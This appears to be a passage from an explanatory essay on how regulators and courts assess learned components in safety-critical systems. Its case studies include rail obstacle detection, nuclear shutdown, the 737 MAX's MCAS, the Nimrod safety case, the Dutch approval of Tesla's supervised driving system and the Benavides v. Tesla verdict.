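Rail engineers can set the target by comparison with the driver. One industry principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. At high speed, this is a modest target for obstacle detection, because even if a driver at 160 km/h sees a person 300 metres ahead and brakes immediately, the train is still travelling at about 142 km/h when it reaches them. But at 40 km/h in a depot, the train can stop within 90 metres, so a detector that misses people there could cause deaths that a driver would have prevented.

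Railways can also avoid the problem by keeping people off the track. Driverless metros, which have carried passengers since the early 1980s, often do this with fences and platform doors, but the operator of a car on city streets can't.

### Nuclear plants: shutting down is only the start

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure, temperature and neutron levels with fixed limits. If enough sensors show a measurement past its limit, the system drops the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The requirement is simple and instruments measure these quantities directly, so a learned component would add little.

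A nuclear reactor remains dangerous after the control rods drop because radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts a day later. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down because the tsunami had knocked out their cooling. A fallback controller for a nuclear plant therefore has to keep the plant cool for days.

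The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They start from established nuclear principles, such as several independent layers of protection, and don't ban AI from nuclear plants. They consider both how serious a failure could be and how much autonomy the AI has, so a program that helps staff search maintenance records needs much less evidence than one that controls cooling pumps.

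The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works with fairly detailed design rules. In its 2024 review of gaps in those rules, the NRC expects physics-based models, rather than learned ones, in safety-significant roles, according to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026). The review's concerns include opaque models, rare inputs and situations in which nobody knows the right answer to test against. Grosvenor and colleagues have an interest in this reading because their company develops a system in which physics-based models can overrule learned ones.

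In Britain, the operator has to show that it has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that British safety authorities accept an argument from first principles where no standard exists, but advises caution if the consequences could be severe. An operator could in theory make such an argument for a neural network in a protection system, but it would have to explain why simple limits on pressure and temperature weren't good enough.

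Canada's regulator had a similar dispute over conventional software around 1990, when it delayed the start of the Darlington plant until engineers had checked the code of its computerised shutdown systems against mathematical specifications. Canadian power reactors also have two independent shutdown systems that work in different ways, which would limit the harm if one contained a learned component that failed. Engineers could not check that component the way they checked Darlington's code, because nobody could trace its weights to the specification.

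### Risk, a safe stop or habit?

Cars have learned components in their safety functions, while trains and reactors mostly don't, mainly because cars need them. A driverless car has no simpler way to tell a child from a cardboard box, whereas a railway can rely on signalling and fences, and a reactor's instruments measure the relevant quantities directly. Risk explains why nuclear regulators ask for so much evidence, but it doesn't explain this difference in use, since failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal with a car or a train.

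How much a learned component can do behind a guard depends partly on whether the system can stop safely. A stationary train is fairly well protected because the signalling keeps other trains out of its section, so a false alarm usually only causes a delay, although stopping in a burning tunnel could be deadly. A car that stops in a traffic lane has no such protection. Safe stopping also makes a difference within the nuclear industry. One day after shutdown, a microreactor with 5 megawatts of heat output produces only about 25 kilowatts, which a suitable design can lose to its surroundings without pumps. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed microreactor rule.

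Habit influences assessors most when they treat IEC 61508's advice on fault correction as a general ban on AI. TR 5469 reports that this advice is under review, although the hazards in factories and on railways haven't changed. A general ban would also exclude components that engineers can check against every entry of a table, such as the collision-avoidance networks with their correction tables. An assessor who accepts the original table but rejects the networks because they involve AI needs a better reason, such as possible errors between the table's entries.

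## Who decides that the evidence is enough?

An assessor accepts or rejects a learned component by applying a committee's rules to evidence that the manufacturer chose. An authority decides which standards count as a means of compliance, and it may leave much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff or to a testing company that the manufacturer pays. If the machine later kills someone, a court may re-examine the evidence, often with documents that the authority never saw.

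### Who sits on the committees?

Most people who write safety standards are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so many of them work for companies with products to certify. At ISO, national standards bodies nominate the experts and cast the votes. A full ISO standard needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, while a publicly available specification such as ISO/PAS 8800 needs only a simple majority. Few outsiders know enough about brake software to write rules for it, which is a good reason to include industry, but the people who draft a requirement then often work for the companies that will have to pay to meet it.

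Only governments vote on the UN's vehicle rules, but others help to draft and interpret them. A UN workshop on applying the new rules for driverless cars first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its chairs come from the governments of Canada, France and Japan, and its secretaries come from the carmakers' association OICA and the TÜV Association, whose members are paid to test and certify products. This autumn the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit safety campaign group, joined four governments in proposing stricter rules for handing control back to a driver.

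The group that will amend the UN rules must decide by consensus, which favours wording that everyone can accept, such as "competent and careful human driver". A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this benchmark. The company being assessed would then suggest the benchmark it is judged against, and the authority would need enough expertise to challenge it.

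### Three ways to accept the evidence

| | Aircraft in the US | Cars in the EU | Cars in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the design before sale | The FAA | A national authority | Nobody; the maker certifies its own car |
| Who checks the evidence | FAA staff and authorised company employees | The authority and a technical service | The maker |
| Who pays the checkers | The government and the maker | Mostly the maker, through fees | The maker |
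| What the authority can do later | Ground the fleet | Withdraw the approval or order a recall | Investigate and order a recall |

The FAA can authorise a unit inside an aircraft company to approve designs and test results on its behalf. The unit's members stay on the company's payroll. This arrangement, called delegation, covers most of the routine work of certifying a large aircraft.

In European type approval, a technical service is a testing organisation that the authority has designated. The British system works in much the same way. *Technical Services*, a list from the UK's approval authority, the VCA, names more than two dozen, including TÜV Rheinland, DEKRA and the VCA itself. The maker usually chooses and pays the technical service. Within the EU, the maker can also choose which country's authority to apply to, because an ordinary approval from one country is valid in all of them.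 Authorities and testers therefore compete for customers. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal in 2015, the EU gave the European Commission powers to test cars itself and to fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

An American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that these standards do not explicitly address driverless systems, which leaves the states mainly responsible for overseeing such cars on the road. If a driverless car has a steering wheel and pedals and meets the standards, its maker can sell it without anyone at NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reading a safety case. A car that does not meet a standard needs an exemption. Under NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency now attaches operating conditions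 to exemptions and can change those conditions as the driving system develops.

NHTSA does most of its checking after the cars are on the road. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also opened a docket, a public file for comments, on new guidance for automated driving. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the new guidance will replace guidance from 2017 and that the agency will publish drafts chapter by chapter. Comments are due to close on 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include the safety case, safety management, remote assistance, and verification and validation. The guidance will be voluntary, so a chapter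 on safety cases would not require any company to write one.

Binding rules may take longer. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, these must use objective terms and test procedures. A stopping-distance requirement easily meets that condition, but whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement. The United States may therefore struggle to turn the UN regulation it voted for in June into a federal standard.

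Self-certification lets companies gather evidence on public roads. Waymo could drive 271 million driverless miles because American regulators allowed its cars onto the road before anyone could have proved them safe. The drawback is that the authority may learn about a defect only after it has injured someone, as happened with Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre.

### The 737 MAX: readable code, wrong assumption

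Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 in Indonesia and on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. Both had a conventional flight-control function called MCAS, with no learned parts. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS was meant to counteract this:

1. When the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
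2. If the angle is too large, tilt the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down.
3. If the pilot trims the nose back up, wait five seconds and start again.

An engineer could trace each step to a requirement. On the Indonesian flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing's first version of MCAS acted only if the aircraft was pulling unusually high g-forces, and it moved the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger a powerful movement. Boeing still rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about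 four seconds. US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the one-sensor design.

The assumption about pilots was wrong. In 2019 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator without the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. The real crews also faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

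Delegation made this harder to catch. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key FAA certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged. About 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated unit. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

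The repaired MCAS compares readings from both sensors, stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle gets too large. The comparison takes a few lines of code and would have kept MCAS off on the Indonesian flight. Checking the old code against its requirements could not have revealed the missing comparison, because the requirements specified one sensor. Somebody had to question what Boeing assumed about pilots, and the FAA engineers best placed to do so didn't know how the software had changed.

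### The case for delegation

Delegation has serious defenders. A committee that the US transport secretary appointed after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective way to certify aircraft. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the work itself. The people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. Delegation also has a good record. It was already extensive between February 2009 and April 2018, when no passenger of a US airline died in a crash.

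Delegation is easiest to defend for routine work. A company engineer who checks a familiar part against a settled rule has little to hide or misjudge. MCAS, by contrast, was new to the 737, and its safety depended on a guess about how people would respond. Congress drew roughly this distinction in December 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical new features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also now approve the company's choice of unit members.

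Even if the FAA had done all the certification work itself, it might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because its own test pilots knew about the change to MCAS and its engineers still didn't find out. But the argument that delegated work is routine gives little support to delegating the approval of a learned component, because few settled rules exist for such components and a reviewer has to judge whether the data and the operational design domain are adequate.

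### Nimrod: a safety case as paperwork

A safety case should state assumptions like Boeing's so that a reviewer can challenge them. It can achieve little if nobody reads it critically, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The pipe had been close to the fuel system for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified the danger.

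*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, examined the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the episode "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". He found that people in all three organisations had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as form-filling. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but presented the task as complete. QinetiQ signed it off without reading BAE's reports.

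Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and stop once they find enough. This matters for driverless cars because both UL 4600 and the new UN rules depend on safety cases. An assessor who only checks that a safety case covers every topic on a list could approve one as bad as the Nimrod's.

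Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who operate the aircraft write them instead of outside contractors. Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue for guards around learned components, also want the people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each. Writing the argument down also makes it easier to criticise. Haddon-Cave could show where the Nimrod's safety case went wrong, whereas Holloway and Graydon first had to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C.

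These replies answer Leveson's objection only if some reader has the time, knowledge and independence to reject the argument. QinetiQ was nominally independent but did not do the reading this requires.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, did extensive checks of its own before approving Tesla's supervised driving system, but its decision is still disputed. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, and the driver may take their hands off the wheel. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. The system doesn't fully comply with the UN regulation on driver assistance, so Tesla applied under an EU exemption for new technology. According to Traficom, the Finnish authority, the applicant must show at least the level of safety that the existing rules provide.

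RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, at first for the Netherlands only. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs by RDW and more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas that did not have the system. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

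At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.9 reported injuries over 1.8 million kilometres. Counting injuries therefore could not have shown that the system was as safe as the alternative, and any statistical comparison had to use more frequent events. RDW later reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This record is encouraging, but the distance is only about a sixth of that over which American drivers average one fatality. The record also reflects the combined performance of the software and an attentive driver.

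RDW's safety claim became weaker within months. In its account of the April approval, RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. After the Dutch parliament discussed the approval in June, RDW called the system "at least as safe".

Outsiders can't check either version, because RDW treats much of the evidence as commercially sensitive. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* objects that no public evidence supports the claim of a safety benefit. According to ETSC, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. A later Reuters investigation found the evidence thinner than Tesla claims, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval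 faces safety doubts* (2026). *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) describes internal e-mails in which Tesla pressured RDW during the review. RDW replies that it verified Tesla's data and did not rely on them alone. It has also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

Other governments provided a further check. France and Germany were among those that objected to how the system handled speed and monitored drivers. The version RDW first approved let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In November RDW approved a cut to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, that lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h and the braking distance on a dry road from about 27 metres to 15. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) lists further changes: the margin returns to zero whenever the car starts, warnings to inattentive drivers come earlier,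 and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

Officials can check every one of these changes without looking inside the neural network. RDW could see the 50% margin and accepted it. As with MCAS, the dispute was about what the system should do, and reviewers outside the original approval pursued it.

In early December 2026 the amended Dutch approval was in force and twelve EU countries had recognised it, according to Jakobi. The EU as a whole had not decided. A committee of national governments is due to vote on 15 December, and approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

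The committee meets in private. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a yes vote also obliges the Commission to start adapting the general rules to the new technology. An exemption for one company, based on a confidential file, could therefore shape the rules for every carmaker. Confidentiality is reasonable for source code and training data, but it's hard to see why the number of crashes per million kilometres should be a trade secret.

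### What can assessors inspect for themselves?

RDW could drive the car, repeat tests and audit how Tesla collected its data without understanding the network. An authority could go further, still without that understanding, if it had a working copy of the example car's pedestrian detector. It could run the detector on a million of its own images and keep them secret so the maker couldn't train the detector to pass. The authority would need the images, the computers and people who know which cases to include. Because there is so little guidance on auditing AI, authorities may need money for such staff as much as they need legal access.

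Access gets harder when one company makes the driving system and another makes the car. The UK and the VCA discussed this arrangement in their October 2026 paper on approving driving systems as separate technical units. Under that approval, the supplier has to declare which vehicles the system is for, whereas a part approved as a component can go into any vehicle.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper warns of withheld information, unclear legal responsibility and requirements that are hard to split between the two companies. For example, suppose a supplier validates its system in a car that brakes at 8 m/s², which stops from 72 km/h in 25 metres. A van that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres. The supplier's planner has to account for the longer distance, and the van maker has to know that the planner relies on it. If the supplier keeps its planner secret, the van maker may fit weaker brakes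 to a later model without realising that this invalidates the safety case. The Tempe crash involved a similar boundary, between Volvo's emergency brake and Uber's driving system.

The UK and the VCA suggest shared requirements for safety management and validation of the system in the actual vehicle. Validation in the van would reveal the longer stopping distance. It would be less likely to reveal a known weakness that the supplier has not disclosed, such as poor detection of people in dark coats. Requiring suppliers to give the authority their full list of known weaknesses, and the carmaker a usable summary, would address undisclosed weaknesses more directly.

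### What a court can add

A court can force a company to hand over internal documents, so it can see evidence that few regulators get. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, standing beside the SUV, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

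Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, and argued that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored them too weakly. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

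The jurors judged where Tesla allowed the system to operate, how it monitored drivers and what it told customers, none of which required them to understand a neural network. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's opinion before the trial mentioned a 2016 Tesla video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to Electrek, the jury saw internal Tesla evidence. The Washington Post reported that an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered key crash data from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find them. A regulator that relies on manufacturers' reports might never have seen those data.

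Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) that it has asked the appeal court to reject a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. WLF, which campaigns for business-friendly law, contends in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough for punitive damages. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument, following common practice would protect a maker even where the whole industry's practice is poor. If it rejects the argument, juries may in effect set design rules from individual crashes, without seeing the crashes that a system prevented.

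Under US law, meeting the federal standards does not exempt a carmaker from such claims. Lawsuits therefore provide a second check on self-certification, but a slow one, since the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Many cases also settle, and settlements often keep the evidence private.

A revised EU directive on product liability will give courts stronger powers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. They will also have to presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove. The company can rebut that presumption, but this may be hard if it can't explain why its network failed to detect a child.
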